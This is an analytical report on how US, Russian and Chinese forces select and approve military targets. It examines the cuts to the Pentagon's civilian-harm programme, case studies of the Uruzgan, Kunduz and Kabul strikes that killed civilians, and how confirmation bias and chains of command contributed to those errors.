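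Counts also depend on who qualifies as a civilian. The department found no civilian casualties from its 2025 operations in Latin America, which included attacks on boats it linked to "narco-terrorists". The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes the people on the boats as civilians and puts the deaths at more than 220 by July 2026. Better damage assessment wouldn't settle this disagreement, which is about the legal status of the dead.

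The Pentagon first acknowledged the deaths in Yemen in August 2026, about 16 months after the strikes, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Pentagon says it killed at least 150 Yemeni civilians last year*, although staff are supposed to report damage to a target within hours of receiving information. US Africa Command took until 2025 to accept that a 2018 strike in Somalia had killed a teenage boy as well as the woman and child it had already acknowledged. The command reopened the case after civil society groups sent information, and used new methods to examine the footage.

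### The 2022 action plan and the cuts

The Pentagon had tried to make this work more systematic. In August 2022 it issued the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 11 objectives and 133 actions due by the end of September 2025. Just Security traces the plan to press reports on botched strikes in Afghanistan and Syria and to pressure from civil society. For example, the press had challenged the military's first account of a 2021 strike in Kabul.

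The plan put specialist staff in the commands and led to a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for research and training. It also called for *red teams* to challenge a staff's assumptions and try to catch misidentified targets. A shared database was due to come into use in October 2025.

The Department of Defense Inspector General found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. Slow hiring and weak oversight had already caused delays. That month, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary separately proposed eliminating the centre or cutting it sharply. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the Army stopped funding the database, the steering committee stopped meeting and many of the staff left.

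Senior commanders had opposed abolishing the programme, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Hegseth offered them a choice of cutting 65 percent of the staff, keeping a small office in Washington, or ending the programme. Nine chose the staff cut, and two asked to keep everything. Central Command warned that cuts would raise the risk of "target misidentification". By the start of the war with Iran, the programme had shrunk from just under 200 people to about two dozen. Central Command's share had fallen from 16 people to one, though it had said it needed at least nine.

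Most of the staff are gone, but federal law still requires the Pentagon to have a civilian casualty policy and to maintain the centre. The Pentagon's 2023 instruction on assessing harm also still applies. The inspector general warned that the department might fail to comply with its own policy because it lacked people and tools. The Joint Staff replied that the department was still meeting its legal duties.

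In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff. In September, however, the United States sent no delegation when a civilian protection group it had co-founded met at NATO headquarters (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

### Have assessments changed practice?

Manuals and training have changed more than war plans. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that in 2024 the Joint Staff had updated eight joint publications, including the one on targeting, with lessons about civilian harm. The Joint Special Operations Command created training on cognitive bias, which could help an analyst notice that a vehicle is a tanker even when expecting a launcher. Only three of ten combatant commands showed that they had even partly covered the civilian environment in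 their operational or contingency plans.

It is much harder to show whether any of this saved lives. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, current and former officials told Allam (2026) that the programme would almost certainly have reduced harm over the previous year. They know the work well, but they are judging what might have happened. The official death toll rose from two in 2024 (Al-Monitor, 2026) to 153 in 2025, but the heavier bombing of Yemen, rather than the staff cuts, could explain much of that rise.

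The evidence that the military lost some of its ability to learn is stronger. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation after the US had used 13,629 munitions in Iran, according to The Intercept. He also said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents. One investigation is therefore poor evidence that casualties were few, especially since the command had one person left for this work. Hegseth told Congress the same month that no country takes more measures to minimize civilian harm, according to Airwars.

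Some of the remaining work has moved to software. The Intercept reports that an AI assistant cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 percent in an Army exercise. This tool analyses the civilian environment during operations, but The Intercept doesn't describe any automated assessment of damage after a strike.

The Pentagon commissioned a classified study of lessons from the Yemen campaign. Wes Bryant, the centre's former chief of harm assessments, called the centre's contribution to it "nominal". A serving official told The Intercept that the centre was "boxed out" when it tried to examine the strikes themselves.

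## What went wrong at Uruzgan, Kunduz and Kabul?

In three dynamic strikes in Afghanistan, American forces watched the target for at least an hour before attacking and still killed civilians. The military investigated all three strikes, and its findings help to show which steps of the find-to-assess sequence failed.

| | Uruzgan, 21 February 2010 | Kunduz, 3 October 2015 | Kabul, 29 August 2021 |
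|---|---|---|---|
| Supposed target | Insurgents in three vehicles | A government building held by the Taliban | A militant threatening the airport |
| Actual target | Civilians travelling together | A working hospital | An aid worker's car |
| Time spent watching | About four hours | Over an hour | Eight hours |
| Deaths | 15–16 or 23 | 30 or 42 | 10 |

Where the table gives two death tolls, the lower one comes from US investigators.

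### Uruzgan: a convoy that drove away

At 3 a.m. a US special forces team landed near the village of Khod with 30 Afghan soldiers and police to look for a Taliban bomb factory. The team intercepted radio calls telling insurgents to prepare for an attack. A few miles to the north, the crew of an AC-130 gunship spotted three vehicles heading towards the village. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) reconstructs the morning from the military's transcripts and interviews.

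The only link between the vehicles and the radio calls was that they were in the same area. Yet about a minute after the gunship's crew reported tracking the vehicles, the team's terminal attack controller called them "bad" and said "we're gonna have to work on trying to get enough to engage". He first considered having the gunship fire in front of the vehicles to stop them, but instead asked the crew of a Predator drone to look for weapons, because evidence of weapons could justify a lethal strike.

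The Predator drone's crew worked from Nevada, while image analysts in Florida watched the same video. The gunship left at 5:34, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. The team on the ground could not see the convoy, as Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011) points out, so after the gunship left, the team relied on the Predator crew's description.

That crew found a hostile explanation for almost everything. At 5:37 the analysts reported at least one child. The sensor operator replied that he had seen nobody that short, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quick to report children but not rifles. The crew saw a scuffle beside a vehicle as a possible use of human shields. When the passengers stopped to pray, the pilot took it as proof that they were the enemy, and when he couldn't see weapons, he said that the men were hiding them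 in their clothes. The crew eventually identified three rifles, but nobody found any weapons after the strike.

At 7:38 the pilot told the controller that the analysts could see 21 men of military age and two "possible" children. The controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. Within two minutes the crew and an analyst had decided they were adolescents, and the controller said that "12-13 years old with a weapon is just as dangerous".

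By then the vehicles had turned west, away from the village. At 7:21 they were about 11 kilometres from the nearest friendly troops. They were 21 kilometres from Khod when two Kiowa helicopters destroyed them at about 8:46. The ground force commander authorized the attack because he believed the convoy was trying to outflank him. Under the rules of engagement, he could strike first against an imminent threat, where imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". A convoy could therefore remain an imminent threat while its distance from the troops nearly doubled.

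The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted. They were travelling together in the dark for safety. Six minutes after the attack someone reported women in the wreckage, and the first report of children came within 25 minutes.

The failure came mainly in the fix step, where the safeguard is positive identification. The crew used "positive identification" mostly to mean identifying weapons, but a weapon alone does not make it reasonably certain that a person is a military target. A man might carry a rifle to protect his family on a dangerous road.

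The command posts above the ground commander were a second safeguard and should have given him an independent view. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) says they functioned poorly and failed to give him the evidence that the vehicles were not a threat. The assess step also went badly. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) says two command posts waited 12 hours to report likely civilian casualties, although, according to Stars and Stripes, the drone's video showed women and children.

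Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found no breach of the law or the rules of engagement, but he found that the strike went against the intent of a 2009 directive that General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, had issued to reduce civilian harm. In his report, McHale called the drone crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". McChrystal reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior ones.

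Holder draws a harsher lesson. He argues that the people involved had already decided a strike was desirable and then worked to meet the conditions for a lawful one: weapons, men of fighting age and a threatening movement. He doesn't accuse the crew of knowingly targeting civilians. Nobody in the transcript suggests that the passengers might not be Taliban. He adds that the investigators treated most of this as normal practice. That seems a little unfair to McHale, who found that the crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. Holder also acknowledges that one case can't show how common the pattern is.

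### Kunduz: two buildings, one description

The Taliban seized the city of Kunduz on 28 September 2015. The next day, Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) emailed the coordinates of its trauma hospital there to American and Afghan officials. MSF (2015) says the US Department of Defense and the US Army confirmed receiving them. The US military's no-strike database listed the hospital at the correct location, according to the *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, which US Central Command issued after the investigation.

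On the evening of 2 October, Afghan special forces told the American special forces commander in the city that they would clear a former headquarters of the Afghan intelligence service, which they believed insurgents were using. He agreed to have air support ready. General John Campbell, then the American commander in Afghanistan, explained what followed. In the account by Campbell (2015), in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*, the errors built on one another:

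1. An AC-130 took off 69 minutes early to help troops under fire, so its crew left without the normal briefing or the no-strike data. The troops turned out not to need it, and it went to Kunduz instead.
2. The aircraft's electronic systems failed in flight. The crew could no longer send video or exchange electronic messages with headquarters.
3. The crew believed that someone had fired a missile at them and moved about eight miles from the mission area, where some of their targeting systems were less accurate.
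4. The controller gave them the correct coordinates for the intelligence building, but at that distance their system pointed to an empty field more than 300 metres from it.
5. The crew looked for the nearest large building that fitted the controller's description, and found the hospital.

When the gunship moved back to its original orbit, the same coordinates corresponded to the right building. The crew now had a location and a description that did not match, which was probably the best chance to discover the mistake, but they kept relying on the description.

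The crew did have doubts. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette*, a training presentation about the strike, says that they watched people walking around for more than an hour and saw no weapons. They asked the controller several times to verify the target, and he answered "affirmative". But he couldn't see the building because his video receiver wasn't working, and he was passing on a description from the Afghan force. The crew didn't know this. He was confirming the building he had in mind, so his answer could not reveal that the crew was looking at a different one.

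The last check came a minute before firing, when the crew sent the target's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram Airfield. They were the hospital's coordinates, and headquarters had access to the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match. Staff also believed that the troops on the ground needed immediate protection. According to Campbell, one of the contributing failures was the lack of a single system for checking proposed targets against the list.

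The gunship opened fire at 2:08 a.m. An officer at Bagram took a call from MSF at 2:20, but the headquarters did not understand what was happening until 2:37. The attack lasted 29 minutes by Campbell's figures, so more than half of it came after the warning. The training presentation explains that staff had to verify the report first. While the gunship kept firing, they checked the warning more carefully than anyone had checked the target.

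Estimates of the attack's length differ. MSF estimates that it lasted about an hour, based on its telephone log and accounts from people in the compound. The log includes a message sent at 2:56 insisting that the strikes stop, but staff in Kabul sent it and may not have known exactly when the last shell landed.

Investigators counted at least 30 dead. MSF later raised its count to 42, including 14 of its own staff, and Central Command relayed the higher total without verifying it.

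CENTCOM (2016) reports that the investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses and found that nobody involved knew the building was a hospital. Campbell concluded that some personnel had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. He did not call the strike a war crime, a label that CENTCOM said is typically reserved for intentional acts. Sixteen service members, including a general, faced possible discipline. The penalties were administrative, such as removal from command and letters of reprimand.

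MSF wanted an independent investigation, but the United States refused, according to The Intercept's *Searching for Ground Truth in the Kunduz Hospital Bombing* (2016). It is also unclear what the special forces knew. The training presentation says that the ground force was unaware of any MSF facility in Kunduz. The Intercept cites an Associated Press report that a senior officer in the same special forces group wrote the day before the strike that the Taliban controlled the hospital. Both could be true if the officer's report never reached the team in the city, but that would be another serious failure to pass on information.

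PBS has also asked whether Afghan troops steered the Americans towards the hospital. Some Afghan officers clearly resented the hospital for treating Taliban fighters, and Afghan officials said insurgents were using it as a base, which MSF denied. But the controller passed on correct coordinates for the intelligence building, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to have the hospital bombed.

MSF and the investigators also describe the hospital's markings differently. MSF had put two flags on the roof that Friday, and the building was one of the few in the city with its lights on. Investigators said that it had no internationally recognized medical symbol, such as a red cross, that the crew could readily see at night. Better markings might have helped the crew recognize the hospital, but the military already had its location.

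### Kabul: following the wrong man

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal, a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and many more Afghans at Kabul airport. Commanders expected another attack. Three days later, a strike cell in Qatar wrongly identified Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, as a potential threat and followed him as he drove around the city, according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. The surveillance lasted eight hours, according to The Intercept (2021). A drone then fired a missile at his white car, killing him and nine others. Seven of the dead were children, the youngest aged two, according to the ages published by CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war.

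The military at first defended the strike. The New York Times then used security camera footage and interviews to show that Ahmadi had spent the day driving colleagues and filling containers with water. In September, General Frank McKenzie, the head of Central Command, called the strike "a tragic mistake", CBS News reported.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the Kabul strike from outside the chain of command. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that 29 people gave interviews and that the full report is classified. Said blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", and found neither a violation of law nor criminal negligence. The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike* reports that he recommended no discipline and left the matter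 to commanders. In December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would not punish anyone.

The first failure was again in the fix step. The cell seems to have tracked the car successfully, keeping it in view for hours, but tracking a car doesn't show what its driver intends. The target step, when staff should check for civilians, also failed. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that Said found evidence that children were at the site two minutes before the launch, which left a short time to call off the strike.

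Said defended the strike cell by telling reporters that he had studied the data for weeks, while the cell had to decide "in a matter of hours", according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. He also warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from this case, which he called "very unique". Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* finds that warning hard to accept, because his own account raises questions about the methods behind the whole programme. The similarities to Uruzgan support these doubts, although two cases 11 years apart can't establish how often such mistakes happen.

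### Why hours of watching did not help

Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and accept evidence that fits an existing belief. Invented figures can illustrate its effect in a case like Uruzgan. Suppose the drone crew is initially 80 percent sure that the vehicles are hostile. Insurgents and civilians are about equally likely to stop for dawn prayers, so seeing the passengers pray should leave the figure at 80 percent. If one insurgent convoy in 20 has children in it, compared with one civilian convoy in two, a confirmed sighting of a child should reduce the figure to about 29 percent. The real crew and controller treated the prayers as proof of hostility and reclassified the children as possible fighters, so the sightings of children, which were the most informative evidence, had almost no effect.

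Watching someone for longer can make this worse. Suppose an innocent driver has a 5 percent chance of doing something that looks suspicious in any ten-minute period. The chance of at least one such moment is about 14 percent over half an hour and about 91 percent over eight hours. Staff who record the suspicious moments and ignore the ordinary ones will therefore build a case against almost anyone they follow for a day.

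Haste alone doesn't explain these errors. The people watching also needed someone to test their first interpretation, such as an analyst who had to describe the convoy without knowing what the ground team suspected. The red teams in the Pentagon's 2022 plan on civilian harm were meant to do this kind of work. At Uruzgan, the analysts in Florida partly played that role, but the drone crew could dispute their findings before passing them on.

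The Kunduz crew behaved somewhat differently. They noticed that the situation was unclear and kept asking about it, as a careful crew should. Their questions didn't help because the person they asked knew less than they did about the building in their sights.

### Who knew, and who could decide

In Uruzgan, information passed from analysts in Florida to the crew in Nevada, then to the controller and the ground commander. Along the way, the reports continued to mention the children but described them as older. In Kunduz, the description of the target passed from the Afghan force through the American ground team to the gunship. The crew could see the building but did not know it was a hospital, while the headquarters had the hospital's coordinates but no video. The commander who requested the strike could not see the building and apparently did not know a hospital was there.

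Authority was also unclear in Kunduz. Campbell says the special forces commander lacked the authority to direct the attack under the circumstances. The Intercept reports that Campbell himself had delegated strike authority to a tactical commander before leaving for Washington, and that two American-led missions with different mandates were operating in the country. A military spokesman conceded that "It's not always clear under what authority an action is taken." The training presentation leaves students to discuss whether the aircraft, the ground force or the headquarters has primary responsibility for positive identification. This is worrying because each could assume that another had done it.

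This explains less about Uruzgan, where the ground commander did authorize the strike. Special forces there reported through a separate chain of command until March 2010, when McChrystal took direct control of most of them. Stars and Stripes could not establish whether the February strike prompted the change.

The no-strike list mattered only in Kunduz. After that strike, the military began loading the list onto aircraft before take-off, and CENTCOM says that more than 9,000 personnel received extra training. Loading the list addresses the failure, because a crew that has lost its data link can still check its target against the protected sites. It would not have protected the Hazara families or Ahmadi, because a no-strike list records fixed places, not people in vehicles.

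The list may also help explain why only the Kunduz investigation led a commander to conclude that people had failed to comply with the law. A hospital's recorded coordinates are a definite standard for judging conduct, but a mistake about the people in a car is much easier to call reasonable when the standard is "reasonable certainty".

### Do dynamic strikes kill more civilians?

Three disasters can't show whether dynamic strikes are more dangerous than planned ones. Human Rights Watch's *Troops in Contact* (2008) compared planned strikes on chosen targets in Afghanistan with unplanned strikes, which mostly supported ground troops who had met the enemy. It found that planned strikes rarely killed civilians and that almost all the civilian deaths came from unplanned ones.

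AIN's *Report Scores Civilian Deaths, Shortcomings in U.S./NATO Afghan Air Ops* (2008) cites Human Rights Watch's estimate that 47 air strikes killed 556 civilians between January 2006 and July 2008, or about 12 per strike. NATO and Central Command disputed the figures. AIN writes that planned missions caused no casualties, but Human Rights Watch says they caused "few".

One would expect some difference, because planners have more time to study a target's surroundings. NATO lawyers told Human Rights Watch that planned strikes also required someone to identify the target visually, which gave the pilot a chance to see civilians and call off the attack.

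Counting the deaths from each kind of strike doesn't show which kind is more dangerous, because the count also depends on how many strikes of each kind there were. Suppose a force carries out 900 dynamic strikes and 100 planned ones, and 5 percent of each kind kill civilians. Dynamic strikes would then account for 45 of the 50 harmful strikes, or 90 percent, even though they were no more likely to kill civilians. This matters for the later war in Iraq and Syria, where the vast majority of strikes were dynamic.

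Even a comparison of rates can mislead through a *selection effect*, because dynamic and planned strikes happen in different circumstances. In another invented example, 10 percent of strikes near villages kill civilians and 2 percent of those in open country do, regardless of planning. If 80 percent of dynamic strikes and 20 percent of planned ones are near villages, the overall rates will be 8.4 percent and 3.6 percent. Dynamic strikes would look more than twice as dangerous, even though planning made no difference.

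The real circumstances probably do differ in this way. Insurgents often choose where to attack a patrol, and they may choose a village. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020) cites an earlier Human Rights Watch explanation that special forces worked in small, lightly armed groups and so often needed rapid support. Staff planning strikes can also drop the most dangerous ones or wait for people to leave. This makes the remaining strikes look safer, but it is also one of the benefits of planning, so a fair comparison shouldn't remove its effect altogether.

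Later evidence doesn't settle the matter. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* cites a study that found drones about ten times as likely as other strike aircraft to cause civilian casualties, which is striking because drones can watch a target for so long. But the study compared types of aircraft rather than planned and unplanned strikes, and drones may have flown different kinds of missions. A better test would match strikes by place, type of target and danger to friendly troops, and include attacks that commanders called off. The military may have those records, but no public dataset seems to allow the comparison.

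Dynamic strikes probably carry more risk to civilians than deliberate ones, because staff know less about the surroundings and have fewer chances to correct a mistake. The size of the difference is unknown. Planned strikes can also kill civilians, as happened at the school in Minab.

The military's main reply is that many of these strikes protect troops under fire. Campbell told The Intercept that if soldiers had to wait for a request to go up the chain of command, "by that time, the guys on the ground are dead". An ordinary Afghan request for a strike took two or three days to approve, while one made in combat could take less than 20 minutes. Counts of civilian deaths don't include the soldiers a strike saves, so a comparison based only on those counts leaves out much of the reason for striking quickly.

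This is a strong argument for keeping the fast procedure, but it fits the three cases poorly. The Uruzgan convoy was 21 kilometres from the troops and had been moving away from them for hours. In Kunduz, the Americans had been in heavy fighting for days, but investigators found that the crew saw no hostile activity at the hospital, and The Intercept reports that the strike was not necessary to protect the force. In Kabul, the fear of another bombing was real, but Ahmadi had nothing to do with the threat.

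Human Rights Watch also traced part of the problem to the combination of light ground forces and overwhelming air power, which a commander chooses before anyone has seen a target. A larger patrol might need fewer emergency strikes, but it would also put more soldiers at risk.

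## Do Russia and China place these decisions in the same hands?

Russia and China seem to divide targeting decisions differently from the US and NATO, where staffs prepare options and a commander chooses. A Russian commander does much of the planning personally, and the staff checks the plan and carries it out. A Chinese commander shares authority with a political commissar and a Communist Party committee, though outsiders know little about how the three would handle an individual target.

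Neither country has published an equivalent of NATO's targeting manual. *The Russian Military Decision-Making Process & Automated Command and Control* (McDermott and Bartles, 2020) draws almost entirely on Russian military publications and journals because Russia classifies its current regulations. China brought in a trial framework for joint operations in November 2020 but did not publish the text. Foreign analysts rely heavily on textbooks, which show what officers study but not what orders they would receive.

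The war in Ukraine provides evidence of Russian practice, although much of it comes from Ukrainian soldiers, Russian strike videos and Western researchers. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

### Russia's two strike systems

Russian doctrine pairs sensors with weapons in two systems. The *reconnaissance-fire system* connects drones, radars and observers to artillery for attacks on nearby targets. The *reconnaissance-strike system* uses missiles and aircraft against targets farther away. Soviet planners worked on both before 1991.

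In the Russian military, a target's distance largely determines which headquarters handles it. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026), drawing on *Russian Military Strategy* (Kofman, Fink and colleagues, 2021), describes brigades and divisions as leading the fight up to 40 kilometres behind the enemy's front line, corps and armies up to 200, and a theatre-level grouping up to 500 or more. A brigade or division would therefore handle a missile launcher 30 kilometres behind the line, and a corps or army would handle one at 150. In Ukraine, these boundaries have blurred as cheap weapons have gained range.

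Before the invasion, information from a Russian drone passed through several people before it reached the guns. Grau and Bartles (2018), in *The Russian Reconnaissance Fire Complex Comes of Age*, found that drone operators worked out a target's coordinates and usually passed them to observers in an artillery reconnaissance vehicle, who passed them to the officers directing the fire. The artillery commander normally sat with the infantry or tank commander, away from the guns. Each person in this chain could catch a mistake, but those at the end depended on the drone operator's judgment of what the target was.

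Some of that judgment could pass to a machine. Grau and Bartles describe a tablet computer called Strelets that sends a query to an unrecognized object. If a friendly object answers, the soldier hears a signal. If the device gets no answer, it labels the object a "foe". A civilian bus would not answer either, so a soldier who trusted the label could mistake it for an enemy vehicle.

### Planning by norms

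Russian artillery planners use *norms*, fixed figures for the fire needed to cause a given level of damage. The commander chooses the level, and the staff uses charts called nomograms to convert it into a volume of fire. *The Russian Way of War* (Grau and Bartles) defines *annihilating* a group of unobserved targets as firing enough rounds to destroy an expected 50–60 percent of them. *Suppressing* the group requires an expected 30 percent. U.S. Army (2025) describes the same basic method but defines annihilation as a 70–90 percent loss of effectiveness, rather than as a share of targets destroyed, and uses 50–60 percent for a separate mission, *destruction*.

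*The Determination of Army Artillery Ammunition Needs in Conventional Warfare*, a CIA translation of a Soviet article from the journal *Military Thought*, gives a norm of two guns per hectare for neutralizing the troops and weapons in a strongpoint. By that norm, a hypothetical strongpoint of 300 by 200 metres, or six hectares, would need 12 guns, even if houses covered two of those hectares.

US and NATO staffs would estimate the civilian harm separately, but none of these accounts describes a Russian equivalent. Russian commanders may still consider civilians, though the published method gives them no figure for the likely harm.

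Grau and Bartles say that Russian planners see massed fire as mathematically guaranteeing the desired damage, but the norms are averages. If suppressive fire gives each of ten vehicles an independent 30 percent chance of destruction, the expected loss is three vehicles, but there is about a 38 percent chance of losing two or fewer.

Planners also decide on some fire in advance. Grau and Bartles explain that a *standing barrage*, a wall of shells across an enemy's route, begins landing 60–70 seconds after the enemy is detected. Planners place it 150–200 metres from tree lines and the edges of towns because an enemy leaving cover would have moved past those features by the time the shells land. The stated reason for this distance is timing, so any protection it gives residents is incidental.

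### A commander with a small staff

In the US Army, the staff develops several courses of action for the commander to choose from. The Russian commander personally produces the plan, often by marking a map and choosing from manoeuvres the troops have already rehearsed, and his staff then calculates whether the forces and supplies are sufficient. McDermott and Bartles point out that a strong American staff can make up for a weak commander by offering several workable plans, whereas the Russian system depends much more on the commander's ability.

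This can save time, because rehearsed manoeuvres need little preparation, but it also means fewer people are likely to propose an alternative. Russian commanders at lower levels have little or no concept of *commander's intent*, the statement of purpose that lets Western subordinates adapt a plan when circumstances change. McDermott and Bartles also report that Russian commanders tend to wait for all the information before deciding, which would be a serious weakness if an enemy cut their communications.

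However, lower levels of the Russian military make some firing decisions. In *Russian Strike Complexes*, a US Army video, Anderson (2024) describes a system in which planning and target selection are centralized, but lower levels detect targets and decide whether to fire, "often without analysis". This most likely means that senior officers choose which kinds of target matter and junior officers decide whether a particular object is one of them. If so, a junior officer can fire quickly at an apparent launcher but has little help in recognizing a decoy. Battersby (2024), also published by the US Army, similarly warns that a lack of human analysis leaves Russian forces open to deception.

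### Critically important targets

For long-range strikes, Russian planners have a *strategic operation for the destruction of critically important targets*. RAND concludes that if Russia thought war with NATO was inevitable, it would aim to strike first and stop key targets from functioning. Depriving an airbase of fuel might be enough, even if its aircraft survived.

Russian theorists disagree about what to hit. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe one school that would use long-range weapons mainly to defeat the enemy's society by wrecking its economy. Another would first attack the forces most able to strike Russia and turn to civilian infrastructure later, to signal that nuclear use was near. A third would focus on finding and hitting moving military targets. The first two are hard to reconcile with the legal duty to attack only military objectives, since a power station is not a military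 objective merely because its loss would frighten people.

The General Staff in Moscow is at the centre of this planning. General Valery Gerasimov has been its chief since 2012, and his long tenure has probably increased centralization, according to CNA's *The Central Brain of the Russian Armed Forces* (2024).

### What happened in Ukraine

Before the invasion, a Russian general claimed that the cycle from detection to engagement took "literally 10 seconds". In exercises, it had taken three to four minutes. RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine* reports cycles of three minutes when the system worked and 30 minutes in other cases. A shell takes about 75 seconds to travel 25 kilometres, so a three-minute attack at that range leaves 105 seconds to locate the target, decide and aim. The general's figure can't include the shell's flight unless the target is very close.

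Many strikes in 2022 were far slower. CEPA's *Adaptation Under Fire* cites Russian reports of delays of up to four hours for artillery missions. Most army units either lacked the Strelets tablet or misused it. Russian forces also fired scarce ballistic missiles at single vehicles and, in one account, three at a reconnaissance platoon. They fell back on massed shelling, and a journalist saw them fire 480 rockets at one position. This was closer to the old norms than to the fast, precise system theorists had described.

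Long-range strikes had the opposite problem, too much central control. Target data went to Moscow and then to the military districts, which put it into a 24-hour strike plan. A mobile air defence launcher could easily move in that time.

The largest change near the front was the use of small drone teams. A reconnaissance drone that can fly for about four hours finds a Ukrainian gun and keeps it in view until a Lancet arrives. The Lancet is a *loitering munition*, a drone that searches or waits for a target and then dives into it. The reconnaissance operator watches the strike and orders another if it fails. One team can find, track, attack and assess a target without passing coordinates to distant guns. Some Lancets also search with their own cameras, but they can fly for only about 40 minutes, so their operators may be tempted to accept a doubtful target before time runs out.

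LostArmour, a pro-Russian website, recorded just over 1,800 Lancet strikes in 2024, about twice its total for the previous two years combined. Roughly 1,300 were against artillery. The site counts only the strikes it finds, and failed attacks are probably less likely to appear.

The Rubicon Centre, a Russian drone unit, seems to have unusual freedom to develop its own tactics. It concentrates on Ukrainian drone crews, radars, jamming equipment and supply routes. The unit's apparent freedom is evidence of delegation in practice, but it doesn't show who authorizes each attack or what a crew must do if civilians are nearby.

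Command of the long-range campaign moved the other way. After General Sergei Surovikin took over the war in October 2022, attacks became more focused, and about 70 percent of the strike campaign targeted the electricity grid. Planners sent cheap Shahed drones against substations and kept cruise missiles for large power plants. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans suggest that a new joint planning centre may explain the change, but they infer its role partly from Ukrainian accusations against Russian officers. They also find that waves of attacks typically come four to eight days apart, so planning may not have become much faster even though each wave lasts longer.

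Ukraine's railways run largely on electricity, which gives some of these strikes a military rationale. But a substation that powers a railway is a different target from one that heats flats. The law requires a judgment about each, and the pattern of strikes can't show whether anyone made those judgments.

US European Command paid for both the CEPA study and the one by Kaushal and Cranny-Evans. Their findings on slow targeting in 2022 are believable partly because Russian sources complained of the same delays.

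### China: breaking the enemy's system

Chinese military writers treat modern war as a contest between opposing systems of forces. In *systems destruction*, the attacker tries to stop the enemy's system from working as a whole, which may not require destroying most of its weapons. Jeffrey Engstrom, an American analyst of Chinese military texts, identifies four aims for such an attack in *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018): to interrupt the flow of information, disable essential functions such as command and reconnaissance, break the physical nodes that support those functions, and upset the timing of the enemy's operations.

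Under this approach, the fuel depot might matter less than a relay station that passes radar data to several missile batteries. American target system analysis also looks for such dependencies, so the approach is closer to US doctrine than one would expect from its name. It may create more legal problems than a search for tanks would, because the relay station could also carry ambulance calls.

A *joint firepower strike* applies the idea by combining missiles, aircraft, ships and long-range rockets against selected targets. The Pentagon's annual reports on China's military describe an air and missile campaign against Taiwan that could hit air bases, radars and communications. The campaign might stand alone or prepare for a landing.

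Since 2016, China's regional theatre commands have been responsible for joint operations under the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Their joint command posts would turn broad objectives into plans and assign tasks to the services. The commander and the political commissar belong to the Party committee, which decides major questions collectively. The commander then directs operations. In an emergency, leaders may act first and report to the committee afterwards.

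It is unclear whether a Party committee would approve a target list or only the campaign plan. A committee could hardly meet in time to decide on a launcher due to leave in 25 minutes, so an officer in the command post would presumably decide under earlier guidance. That is an inference from the general rules, and it cannot be checked against any public record of a Chinese wartime strike.

Chinese writing about AI in command is both ambitious and cautious. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) found that Chinese strategists expected combat to become too fast for humans to follow. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick found that Chinese defence experts worried that AI systems might not be trustworthy enough to use. A 2025 commentary in the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, argued that AI should assist commanders without replacing them. In November 2024, Presidents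 Xi and Biden agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement did not cover conventional strikes.

The Chinese Communist Party has its own reason to keep people in charge, because software that chose targets would take authority from Party committees as well as from commanders. But "human control" could mean approving every strike or approving a plan that software then carries out, and newspaper commentaries don't make clear which.

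### The three systems compared

| Question | US and NATO doctrine | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks targets? | Staffs nominate; a commander or delegate approves | Senior commanders set the choices; lower units find targets and fire | Joint command posts plan; the Party committee's role in target lists is unclear |
| How far does authority go down? | To named holders, sometimes an aircrew | Little freedom in doctrine; some drone units appear to have more in Ukraine | Unknown, apart from the emergency rule |
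| How do staffs calculate damage? | Weaponeering and a separate estimate of civilian harm | Norms for guns, rounds and damage; no known civilian estimate | By the effect on the enemy's system; no known civilian estimate |
| Where does legal review enter? | During target development, approval and execution | Unclear | Unclear |
| Who handles fleeting targets? | Officers or crews acting under earlier guidance | Artillery and drone teams nearby; higher commands at long range | Presumably the command post |

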